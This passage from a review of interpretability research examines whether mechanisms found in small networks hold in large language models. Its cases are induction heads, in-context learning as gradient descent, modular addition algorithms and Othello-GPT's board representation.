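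Their results also leave some doubt about how much the model relies on induction heads. Its total prefix-matching score fell steeply once they had removed more than 40% of the heads, while accuracy held up until they had removed about 70%. The model could therefore lose much of its capacity for prefix matching with little loss of accuracy. However, the strongest induction heads may have been among the 30% that remained, so this doesn't show that induction heads are unimportant.

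Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, directly removed induction heads from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B and measured accuracy on prompts containing worked examples. In one task, the model had to label four-letter sequences "Foo" if they alternated, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if they did not. The table gives accuracy with ten examples, where guessing would score about 50%.

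| Condition | Llama-3-8B | InternLM2-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 91.3% | 88.1% |
| Without the 1% of heads that score highest on prefix matching | 59.7% | 73.4% |
| Without 1% of heads, chosen at random from the same layers | 85.9% | 86.9% |

Ordinary language tasks gave a similar result. When Llama-3-8B had to tell subjective sentences from objective ones, ten examples improved its accuracy, and removing the top 1% of induction heads cut that improvement by 63.8%, against 11.8% for random heads. Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier. On the alternating-letters task, this reduced Llama-3-8B's accuracy to 65.3%, nearly as low as removing the heads did. They concluded that induction heads are a fundamental mechanism of in-context learning, but allowed that there may be others.

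Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, reached a very different conclusion. They examined twelve models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from Pythia, four from GPT-2 and one from Llama 2. They compared induction heads with *function-vector heads*, which carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. Adding this representation to a model's internal values often enables the model to perform the task without useful examples.

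To score a head $a$ for induction, Yin and Steinhardt gave the model a sequence of 50 random tokens, $r_1$ to $r_{50}$, followed by a second copy, $r'_1$ to $r'_{50}$. The *induction score* is

$S_I(a) = \sum_{i=1}^{50} a_{r'_i \to r_{i+1}}$

where each term is the weight that the head, acting at a token in the second copy, gives to the token that came next in the first. They averaged this over 1,000 sequences and divided by the head's total attention, so that the score lies between 0 and 1.

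The *function-vector score* comes from an intervention. The researchers shuffled the answers in a prompt, so that "hot" might be paired with "short", and then replaced the head's output with its average output on correctly labelled prompts for the same task:

$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^{t})[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt, $\bar{a}^{t}$ is the head's average output for task $t$, and $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's score for the right answer $y$. A head scores highly if its average output helps the model answer correctly despite the useless examples.

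Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the twelve models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores. But the scores are correlated. In most models, the top heads on one score ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile on the other, so removing many induction heads is likely to remove some function-vector heads too. To separate their effects, Yin and Steinhardt used *ablation with exclusion*. They removed the heads with the highest induction scores but spared any in the top 2% by function-vector score, and then did the reverse.

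They measured accuracy on 19 language tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. Without exclusion, removing induction heads reduced accuracy more than removing random heads did. With exclusion, in models above 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy about as little as removing random heads did, whereas removing function-vector heads still reduced it substantially. In the 70-million-parameter model, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

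The comparison between function-vector heads and induction heads is slightly uneven. Yin and Steinhardt chose function-vector heads for their causal effect on similar tasks, but chose induction heads only for where they attend in random text, so one would expect function-vector heads to matter more on these tasks. This doesn't affect the comparison between induction heads and random heads, which is stronger evidence against the 2022 hypothesis.

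The sample is also narrow, because eleven of the twelve models come from the Pythia and GPT-2 families. With the same illustrative correlation of 0.8 within families as before, the twelve provide about as much evidence as 3.4 unrelated models, so the lower bound on the share of models in which function-vector heads matter more would be about 41%. The twelfth model, Llama 2, had unusually low function-vector scores, which Yin and Steinhardt could not explain.

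### Why the results conflict

Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the main reason their conclusion differs from earlier ones. When they repeated the ablations using token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy, the result reversed in models above 345 million parameters. Removing induction heads had more effect than removing function-vector heads, although the gap narrowed as models got larger. The 2022 finding therefore has some support in larger models on its own measure. Much of the disagreement comes from using "in-context learning" to mean both better prediction later in a text and learning a task from examples. Even within a single model, evidence about better prediction later in a text does not establish a claim about learning from examples.

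Yin and Steinhardt name two further causes, correlated heads and model size. On size, they describe the 2022 study as covering attention-only models with up to three layers. The study covered a wider range, but its ablations were limited to models with up to six layers, so it provided no causal evidence about the sizes at which they found that induction heads mattered least.

These causes do not easily explain Crosbie and Shutova's results. Crosbie and Shutova measured accuracy with worked examples, as Yin and Steinhardt did, and used larger models, so neither the measure nor small model size explains their results. The remaining possible cause is the correlation between induction heads and function-vector heads. But if the top function-vector heads usually rank around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, removing the top 1% of induction heads would miss most of them. Crosbie and Shutova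 did not calculate function-vector scores, so the two sets of heads may overlap more in Llama-3-8B than in the twelve models.

The choice of tasks is a more likely explanation. In Crosbie and Shutova's classification tasks, the right answer is one of the labels already in the prompt, so a head that copies from the prompt can supply it. Many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks, such as giving a word's opposite, need an answer that isn't in the prompt. Running both sets of tasks on the same model, with exclusion, would show whether this explains the difference.

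Researchers also disagree about which heads to call induction heads. According to *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025), Yang and colleagues equated function-vector heads with "symbolic induction heads", which apply the induction rule to abstract variables instead of particular tokens. If that is correct, Yin and Steinhardt's result counts against the version of the 2022 hypothesis in which heads copy literally, but it may support the looser version.

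*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) gives a detailed example of that looser rule. Gao and Gao studied three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters, using prompts that label sentences "foo" or "bar" by a property such as sentiment. Heads in the middle layers add the class of each example sentence to the label that follows it. At the end of the prompt, "reader" heads in later layers attend to labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them. The paper describes these readers as "in effect, induction heads keyed on a class".

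A test on random tokens can still pick out the wrong heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, one of the three models, Gao and Gao ablated sixteen heads selected by an ordinary induction score. This increased the model's preference for the right label over the wrong one by about one nat, because those heads had been counteracting the readers. Crosbie and Shutova, and Yin and Steinhardt, also used scores of this kind to choose which heads to remove. Their experiments therefore test whether heads that match literal repetitions are important, and provide weaker evidence on whether large models use the looser rule.

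Models of similar size can also differ in how much they depend on induction heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary 3-billion-parameter model with two alternatives trained on the same 100 billion tokens. One started with few layers and grew deeper during training by duplicating them, and the other applied a block of layers twice. Removing the top-ranked induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in these two models than in the ordinary one, although function-vector heads remained important.

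### Gradient descent in models trained on regression

Training usually adjusts a model's parameters by gradient descent, which moves them at each step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2023) showed that a simplified attention layer can perform an equivalent computation on the examples in its prompt while its parameters stay fixed.

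Suppose the prompt contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ that follow a linear rule, and the model must predict the $y$ that belongs to a new input $x_q$. One could fit a rule $y = w \cdot x$ by starting with $w = 0$ and taking one step of gradient descent, of size $\eta$, on half the summed squared error. This gives

$w = \eta \sum_i y_i x_i$

so the prediction for the new input is

$w \cdot x_q = \eta \sum_i y_i \, (x_i \cdot x_q)$

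An attention head also adds up what it copies from earlier tokens, weighted by how well each one matches the current token. If the head copies $y_i$ and uses $x_i \cdot x_q$ as the weight, it computes the same sum, and its parameters can supply the constant $\eta$. The equivalence is exact only in *linear* attention, which omits the softmax function that ordinary transformers use to make the weights positive and add up to one. Further layers can carry out further steps. Small linear-attention models that von Oswald and colleagues trained on regression problems learned to behave very much like this construction.

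Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2023), in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?*, also trained transformers on linear regression. They found that the algorithm that best described a model's predictions depended on the model's depth and on the noise in the data. Some models' predictions resembled gradient descent, while others were closer to ridge regression or an exact least-squares solution. So even among models trained only on regression, gradient descent was just one of the algorithms that fitted.

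These models were trained on synthetic tasks, so the results do not show how a model trained on text learns from its prompt. Kapl and colleagues, including von Oswald, now describe the evidence as coming from "restricted regression settings".

Dai, Sun and colleagues (2023) extended the idea to language models in *Why Can GPT Learn In-Context?*, whose subtitle states that language models "secretly perform gradient descent as meta-optimizers". They first rewrote attention without the softmax, so that the examples in a prompt appear to temporarily change the model's parameters. They then compared prompting with fine-tuning (further training on the same examples) in two GPT-style models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters. On six classification tasks, the two procedures changed the models' predictions and internal values in similar ways.

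The algebra supports a weaker claim than the one in the subtitle. Any linear attention layer can be rewritten in this form, whatever its parameters, because summing copied values, each weighted by its match with the current token, is always equivalent to applying some matrix to that token. That matrix is a step of gradient descent only if the copied values also reflect the errors to be reduced. Whether they do in a model trained on text is an empirical question, so Dai and colleagues' case depends on the similarities they measured.

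Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2024) re-examined those similarities in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*. They found that untrained models, which cannot learn from examples in a prompt, received comparable similarity scores, so the scores can't be good evidence that a model learns in context by gradient descent. They also pointed out that when a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only what earlier layers have computed, whereas in ordinary gradient descent the adjustment to a layer also depends on later layers. A variant of gradient descent with the same restriction matched in-context learning better. This leaves open a weaker version of the hypothesis, in which the model uses some layer-by-layer procedure related to gradient descent.

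Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2024), in *Do Pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, objected that the regression studies had trained models specifically to learn from examples, while language models acquire the ability as a by-product of predicting text. They also tested the hypothesis in LLaMa-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary text. In-context learning and gradient descent changed the model's outputs differently, and the size of the difference varied with the dataset and the number of examples.

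Shen and colleagues' test of example order is easier to interpret. A step of gradient descent that uses all the examples at once adds up their contributions, so their order makes no difference. But reordering the examples in a prompt often changes a language model's answers. Gradient descent that takes one example at a time does depend on order, but Shen and colleagues found that its sensitivity differed from that of in-context learning. This is evidence against the forms of gradient descent they tested, though it doesn't rule out every related algorithm. They concluded that the equivalence remains an open hypothesis.

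### What case histories can and cannot establish

A case history can show how a claim came to exceed its evidence, which suggests what to check in other studies. The dispute over induction heads was largely about what the researchers measured and which tasks they used, so enlarging the original models would not have settled it. In the gradient-descent case, comparing the models with untrained ones revealed a weakness that testing more trained models would not have.

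We can't estimate from these two cases how often small-model findings fail to hold in large models. Both concern in-context learning, and researchers retested them because the original claims were prominent and ambitious. Findings that attract little attention or dispute may never be retested. Suppose researchers have published 100 mechanisms from small models, and others have retested ten of them and found that eight fail. If they chose those ten at random, we could estimate a failure rate of around 80%. If they chose them for being famous or doubtful, the total number of failures could be anywhere from 8 to 98.

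## Case history: how models add numbers

Addition is easy to check, and researchers have studied it both in tiny networks trained only to add and in large models trained on text. The best-known tiny network is a one-layer transformer that adds numbers modulo 113, so totals wrap round at 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out its algorithm in unusual detail in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. Later studies show how far that algorithm depends on the network's design, and which parts of it reappear in models trained on text.

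### The clock algorithm

Going by its dimensions, the network has about 230,000 parameters. It reads two numbers, each a single token, followed by an equals sign, and scores the 113 possible answers. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It first memorised these, and began to answer the remaining pairs correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the training pairs. Researchers call this delayed success *grokking*, and Nanda and colleagues aimed to explain it.

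The network turns addition into rotation. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the procedure the *clock* algorithm and illustrated it with a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts three hours. On a 12-hour clock it works like this:

1. The network places each number on a circle. Each hour takes up 30°, so 10 sits at 300° and 3 at 90°. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, which are 0.5 and −0.87 for 10, and 0 and 1 for 3.
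2. It combines them with the identities $\cos(A+B) = \cos A \cos B - \sin A \sin B$ and $\sin(A+B) = \sin A \cos B + \cos A \sin B$. These give 0.87 and 0.5, the cosine and sine of 30°, which is the position of 1 o'clock.
3. It scores each candidate answer by the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the result. The score peaks at 1, where the angle is zero.

With a single circle, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours, 12 and 2, which each score 0.87. With 113 positions on the circle, the neighbours' scores would be within 0.002 of the right answer's. The network therefore uses several circles that space the numbers differently, and adds up their scores. The table adds a second circle to the clock, with 150° between consecutive hours.

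| Candidate answer to 10 + 3 | Score, 30° circle | Score, 150° circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The right answer now leads its closest rivals, 3 and 11, by a full point. For the network itself, the score of a candidate $c$ is approximately

$\text{score}(c) = \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big), \quad w_k = 2\pi k/113$

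where each *frequency* $k$ corresponds to one circle and $\alpha_k$ is its weight. Nanda and colleagues found five important frequencies, and this formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Removing any of the five from the output did serious damage. Removing everything else reduced the loss by 70%.

Nanda and colleagues limited their claims to small transformers trained on modular addition, writing in their abstract that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks". They found broadly consistent results when they changed the networks' depth, the prime modulus or the amount of training data. They also warned that larger models use more and bigger circuits, and that the paper's measures of training progress apply only to small networks on one task.

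### The pizza algorithm

Zhong and colleagues trained two kinds of network to add modulo 59. The first, a standard one-layer transformer, learned the clock algorithm. Step 2 of that algorithm multiplies values from the two numbers, which a standard transformer can do using attention. The second network had fixed attention that gave both numbers the same weight, whatever they were. It learned a different procedure, which Zhong and colleagues called the *pizza* algorithm.

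The pizza algorithm also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but then it averages the two points. On the 12-hour clock, the average of 10 and 3 lies inside the circle at an angle of 15°. The numbers 6 and 7 also add up to 1, and their average lies on the opposite side, at 195°. Doubling either angle gives 30°, the position of 1 on the clock. Every pair that adds up to 1 has its average on the same line through the centre, and each other answer has its own line. The network only has to work out which line the average is on. It can do this with absolute values, which a feed-forward network computes easily.

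This method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The average of 10 and 4 is the centre, and so is the average of 11 and 5, although the answers are 2 and 4. For a single circle, the two algorithms give these scores:

$\text{clock}(c) = \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$

$\text{pizza}(c) = \left|\cos\big(w(a-b)/2\big)\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$

The extra factor in the pizza formula shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle, so researchers can use it to tell the algorithms apart. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the output scores.

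The clock formula still explained 75% of the variance, even though that network was not using the clock algorithm. A high share of variance explained is therefore weak evidence unless researchers also try a rival formula. Removing a frequency would not distinguish the two algorithms either, because both rely on the same circles. The evidence for the clock algorithm in standard one-layer transformers is more specific. Nanda and colleagues found the cosine and sine of the combined angle inside the feed-forward network, and Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the right answer's score did not depend on how far apart the inputs were.

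Zhong and colleagues also trained networks between the two designs by varying how much of the normal attention remained. Networks switched sharply from pizza to clock as attention increased, and wider networks switched at higher levels of attention. Some networks seemed to combine the two algorithms.

Many runs used neither algorithm. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers, and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers, arranged their numbers in clear circles. Others placed them along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left those algorithms for later work. These percentages don't apply to ordinary transformers, since many of the runs had weakened attention and the test for circles was strict. But they show that training a network to perfect accuracy on modular addition doesn't determine which algorithm it learns.

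### Can one description cover both algorithms?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clock and pizza networks are two versions of a more abstract algorithm. They base this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which says when a number can be recovered from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. Each remainder narrows the answer to a set of evenly spaced candidates, and only 10 is in both sets.

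McCracken and colleagues found that each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer to a scattered set of candidates. The sets are approximate because a prime modulus such as 59 has no factors other than 1 and itself. The pattern held in transformers and in plain feed-forward networks with one to four layers. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes the related hypothesis that these designs compute the same geometric function through different intermediate steps.

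If this is right, universality holds at the level of the abstract algorithm. But a description at that level omits details that matter for some purposes. For example, a pizza network, unlike a clock network, handles two numbers poorly on a circle where they lie opposite each other. A researcher who wants to predict errors or the effect of an ablation therefore still has to know which version the network uses.

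Researchers can also miss a shared algorithm by using the wrong analysis. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier work suggested that networks use a messier method to multiply modulo a prime than to add. The paper argues that the method looked messy because researchers searched for waves across the numbers in their usual order. Writing each number as a power of the same base turns multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3: 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so 2 × 6 is $3^5$, or 5. When the paper's analysis ordered the numbers by exponent, it showed that a one-layer transformer trained to multiply modulo 113 used a clean, clock-like method.

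Later papers vary in how carefully they report these results. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) accurately describes the models Nanda and colleagues studied as small transformers trained on modular addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* says that researchers have "fully reverse-engineered" the internal algorithm for modular addition and cites both Nanda and Zhong, although Zhong and colleagues reported several algorithms and left some unexplained. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) assumes that its own model uses the trigonometric algorithm because the model has attention. This is a reasonable guess for a small standard transformer, but the transition between clock and pizza also depends on width, so attention alone doesn't show which algorithm a model uses.

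### Two explanations of the same networks

Clock and pizza are algorithms in different networks, but researchers have also disagreed about what a single kind of network does. Modular addition is an example of a *group*, a set of operations in which doing one after another always has the same effect as a single operation in the set. The 120 ways of rearranging five objects form another group. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained 56 small networks to combine operations from seven groups, with two network designs per group and four random seeds per design.

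Chughtai and colleagues proposed that every network turns the two elements into matrices, multiplies the matrices and reads the answer off the product. The clock algorithm is a special case in which the matrices are rotations. Networks that differed only in their seeds often learned different sets of matrices. The researchers therefore distinguished weak universality, in which networks share a family of algorithms, from strong universality, in which they share the same features and circuits. They found evidence for the weak form and against the strong one, and concluded that studying one network was not enough. They noted that they had not tested larger models on practical tasks.

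Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup for rearrangements of five and six objects, trained 228 networks, and came to a different conclusion. Except in the simplest case, they found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices. They found that individual neurons responded to sets of rearrangements that shared a property, such as moving a certain object to a certain place. The network could identify the answer by combining enough of these responses. Stander and colleagues argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted both accounts, and they could not replicate the rest. They also replaced the function that each neuron applies to its input with the absolute value, which should make neurons that work the way they described more precise, and the loss fell.

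Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found structure that both teams had overlooked and used it to partly reconcile the two accounts. They then tested their explanation on the principle that researchers who understand a network should be able to prove that it reaches some level of accuracy faster than by trying every input. For networks trained on five objects, they could use their explanation to guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone. The other 55% may still work in the same way, but the proof doesn't establish it.

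This dispute shows that checking an account in many models does not guard against misreading all of them in the same way. Chughtai and colleagues had checked theirs in 56 networks, which made it unlikely that they had just picked an unusual one.

### Why ordinary addition is a different task

A model that used only a 12-hour clock would give 1 as the answer to 10 + 3. Ordinary addition doesn't wrap round, so a model also needs some way to keep track of size. However, ordinary addition contains modular addition. For example, the last digit of 47 + 36 is 3, which is 7 + 6 modulo 10. Each of the other digits is also a sum modulo 10, including any carry from the right.

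The tokeniser determines which of these smaller sums a model has to compute. Suppose it splits 1,700 into "1" and "700", and 2,600 into "2" and "600". The last token of the answer is 700 + 600 modulo 1,000, or "300". But the model writes from left to right, so it has to compute the carry from 700 + 600 before it can produce the "4" in 4,300. Nanda and colleagues' network never had to compute carries, because each number and answer was a single token and the addition was modular.

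*Convergent Evolution* (2026) tested the effect of tokenisation by training models on addition from scratch. When numbers took up several tokens, the models had to compute a sum modulo 1,000 for each token of the answer, and they developed circular representations. When each number was a single token, several strategies worked, and the representations depended on the optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters. Tokenisation can therefore affect whether a model represents numbers in circles, even when the sums are the same.

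Carries also produce errors. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes an account by Wen and colleagues of how language models add long numbers, such as those with ten digits. In this account, the model's internal carry signal is noisy, and the answer is off by one when the noise pushes the signal across the boundary between two digits. The clock algorithm for modular addition has no equivalent error.

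### Addition in models trained on text

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) searched models trained on text for *Fourier features*, which are components that rise and fall regularly as a number increases. According to *Close enough?*, they studied a fine-tuned GPT-2 XL (1.5 billion parameters) and prompted GPT-J (about 6 billion) and Phi-2 (about 2.7 billion). They also extended the analysis to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the evidence there is less direct because those models are closed.

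Zhou and colleagues found that the feed-forward layers mainly used slow waves to approximate the size of the answer, while the attention layers used fast waves for modular arithmetic. For 47 + 36, slow waves might indicate an answer around 80, and a wave that repeats every ten numbers could indicate that it ends in 3. Together these give 83. The fast waves resemble the circles in Nanda and colleagues' network, but that network doesn't estimate size, because addition modulo 113 doesn't require it.

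Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, combined size and periodicity in a helix. On a spiral staircase with ten steps to a turn, 3, 13 and 23 lie directly above one another, so the position around the staircase gives the last digit and the height gives the size. Kantamneni and Tegmark proposed that language models represent $a$ and $b$ as helices and use the clock algorithm to produce a helix for $a+b$. In their account, feed-forward layers 14 to 18 build this third helix, and mainly layers 19 to 27 turn it into the answer.

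At some layers, a description of the $a+b$ helix with nine adjustable numbers fitted the model's internal values at the last token better than a standard statistical summary with 27 dimensions. Kantamneni and Tegmark found the same kind of helix in two other models and took this as "compelling evidence that all three models use the Clock algorithm". The evidence is stronger for the helix than for the clock, because a pizza network also computes the cosine and sine of the combined angle before it scores the answers. Finding these values therefore doesn't show how the model produced them. To tell the algorithms apart, researchers would need to examine the step where the model combines $a$ and $b$, as Zhong and colleagues did.

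Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, proposed almost the opposite account, that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". They classified individual neurons by the simple rules these seem to follow, such as responding when the result falls in a certain range or its digits fit a certain pattern. One neuron, for example, most strongly raised the scores of "5", "005" and "05". On this account, many neurons each favour a different set of answers, and the right answer scores highest because it belongs to more of the sets, without any component computing the sum.

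These accounts may overlap more than their titles suggest. A wave that repeats every ten numbers and peaks at 3, 13 and 23 looks like a rule for answers that end in 3, and a slow wave looks like a rule for answers in a certain range. Some of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristic neurons could therefore be parts of a helix. The teams still disagree about whether those parts form a single algorithm. Researchers could test this by checking whether the clock account predicts what the heuristic neurons contribute, including on sums the model gets wrong.

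Anthropic's study *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) adds evidence for separate rules. It traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model of undisclosed size, on particular prompts. An online review of the paper describes features that act like entries in a lookup table. One becomes active when the two inputs end in 6 and 9, and makes answers that end in 5 more likely. This determines the last digit of 36 + 59 but not the tens digit, so another part of the model has to supply that.

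The method also makes the evidence about Haiku less direct than an ablation in GPT-J would be. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues) explains that researchers trace the steps in a *replacement model*, in which more interpretable components imitate the original's feed-forward layers. The tracing can reveal Haiku's own mechanism only as far as the imitation is accurate.

### What carried over from the tiny networks

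Periodic representations of numbers have also turned up in larger models. Zhou and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark found them in several models with billions of parameters, and *Close enough?* cites later work that found them across model families. The title of *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) extends the claim to language models in general. This is still too broad for the evidence, because whether models trained on addition alone develop circular representations depends on the tokeniser and optimiser.

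The circles in the two kinds of model may also have different origins. Nanda and colleagues' network used frequencies such as 14 and 35, whose waves repeat about every 8 and every 3 numbers and have no connection to decimal digits. Periods such as 10 and 100 would suit a model trained on text, because people write numbers in base ten. Researchers could predict from the tiny network that language models would represent numbers with waves, but not which waves.

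The idea of one clean algorithm for the whole task has not carried over to language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark credit Nanda and colleagues with inspiring their proposal, so the tiny network was a useful source of hypotheses. But the studies of language models describe estimates of size, rules for particular digits, and carries, none of which were part of the original result. A language model may not use modular addition even when the task is modular. Finding the month six months after October is addition modulo 12, yet *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama reasons about cyclic concepts by ordinary addition in base ten.

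## Case history: models trained on games and synthetic tasks

A network trained only on game moves differs from a commercial language model in its training data as well as its size. Readers have nevertheless used a network that learned the board game Othello to argue that language models build models of the world, and networks trained on mathematical functions and letter puzzles to argue that language models can't generalise or reason. The work on functions and letter puzzles is behavioural, which means it compares a network's outputs with the right answers and doesn't look for a mechanism. It is relevant here because negative conclusions, like positive ones, can go further than the evidence supports.

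### Othello-GPT

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one line of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. Working out which moves are legal requires knowing the colour of each disc on the board, which a list of past moves doesn't give directly.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer called Othello-GPT to continue lists of Othello moves. The model had about 25 million parameters, judging by its dimensions. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and its training data didn't include the board or the rules. They trained one version on part of a collection of about 140,000 championship games, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves.

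The version trained on random games predicted an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network. To test whether the network had memorised games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and retrained the network without the games that began with it, a quarter of all possible games. Its error rate on the excluded games was 0.02%.

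They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's internal values. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of those values, while a nonlinear probe is itself a small network. The table shows the error rate at the best layer.

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on championship games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
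| Trained on random games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

A nonlinear probe might compute the board state from traces of the moves, in which case its success would reveal little about Othello-GPT. In a control test on an untrained network, the probe did badly, so training must have made the board easier to decode.

Li and colleagues tested whether the network used this information by altering it. They picked a square, such as one that held a white disc, and adjusted the network's internal values until the probe classified the disc as black. They repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers could otherwise restore the original colour from earlier information. If the network used the information, its predictions should then match the legal moves on the altered board. In 1,000 test positions, the average number of wrongly included or omitted moves fell from 2.68 without the intervention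 to 0.12 with it. Another 1,000 positions were a demanding test because no legal game could reach the altered board, so the network can't have seen it in training. The average for these fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

Li and colleagues concluded that Othello-GPT maintains a representation of the board and uses it to predict moves. Their evidence supports this for the network they studied. They left models trained on natural language to later work, and suggested starting with those whose training text included game transcripts.

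### The linear reanalysis

They also concluded that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way". Neel Nanda and his co-authors re-examined this in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They used the same network, the version trained on random games, but labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was or to the opponent, rather than by whether it was black or white. A linear probe could then read the board accurately.

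A little algebra shows why the wording mattered. Let $c$ be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let $m$ be 1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it doesn't, and let $t$ be 1 on black's turn and −1 on white's. Then

$c = m \times t$

A linear probe can read off $m$ if the network stores it. Even if the network also stores $t$, the probe can't recover $c$ across both players' turns, because that requires multiplying $m$ by $t$ and a linear probe can only compute weighted sums. A nonlinear probe can do the multiplication, which is why it succeeded with black and white.

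The original interventions still showed that the network used information about the board, but a claim about the form of that information was wrong. As with the networks trained on group operations, repeating the same analysis in more networks might not have exposed the mistake.

### From a board to a world model

Li and colleagues use *world model* to mean an understandable internal model of the process that produces the training sequences. In their introduction, they describe a dispute about whether language models have world models or only memorise statistical regularities. Some critics had argued that training on sequences is inherently limiting. Othello-GPT is good evidence against the strongest version of that argument, since it learned to track a board from only lists of moves.

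The Othello result is much weaker evidence that models trained on text track the situations they read about. In Othello, the board determines which moves can come next, so a network trained to predict moves benefits from tracking it. In ordinary text, a model can often predict the next word from grammar or a common phrase without tracking where anyone in the story is standing. An Othello board also has 64 squares with three possible states each, while the world a newspaper article describes has no such list of parts. Training on text could therefore put less pressure on a model to build a world model, and building one could be harder.

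Later descriptions can blur the difference in training data. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) describes Li and colleagues as using the game to study how models induce "world models from text", although Othello-GPT was trained only on lists of squares. The paper partly addresses this difference by testing the hypothesis in several language models and distinguishing those with earlier language training from those without. But success at Othello after language training still wouldn't show how the model processes a novel.

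More direct evidence comes from models trained on text. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) studied the Llama-2 family, whose models have between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Linear probes could estimate where a place is or when a historical figure lived from the internal values a model produced when processing the name. Using these models removes the difference in training data between game-trained models and large language models, and most of the difference in size. However, evidence from probes is only correlational, and storing a city's fixed coordinates is a different task from tracking a board that changes with every move.

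Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported contrary evidence in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*. They trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks nearly always proposed legal turns, but the map implied by their routes contained streets that don't exist, and the networks performed poorly on detours. A high rate of legal moves therefore doesn't by itself establish an accurate world model. Li and colleagues' case is stronger because they also probed and altered their network's internal values.

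The taxi networks were not trained on ordinary text either, so anyone who rejects Othello-GPT for that reason as evidence that language models have world models can't consistently accept the taxi networks as evidence that they don't. The studies also use "world model" to mean different things: tracking a changing board, storing the coordinates of cities, and keeping a map consistent across many routes. A model could do one of these without the others, so the question of whether language models have world models may not have a single answer.

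### Transformers trained on mathematical functions

*Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models* (Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni, 2023) examined how far in-context learning extends beyond the training data. Like the earlier studies of transformers trained on regression, it used sequences of number pairs, each an input $x$ and an output $f(x)$, and no text. The main network had 9.5 million parameters. The paper describes it as "of GPT-2 scale", but although it has as many layers as GPT-2 small, it has less than a tenth of the parameters.

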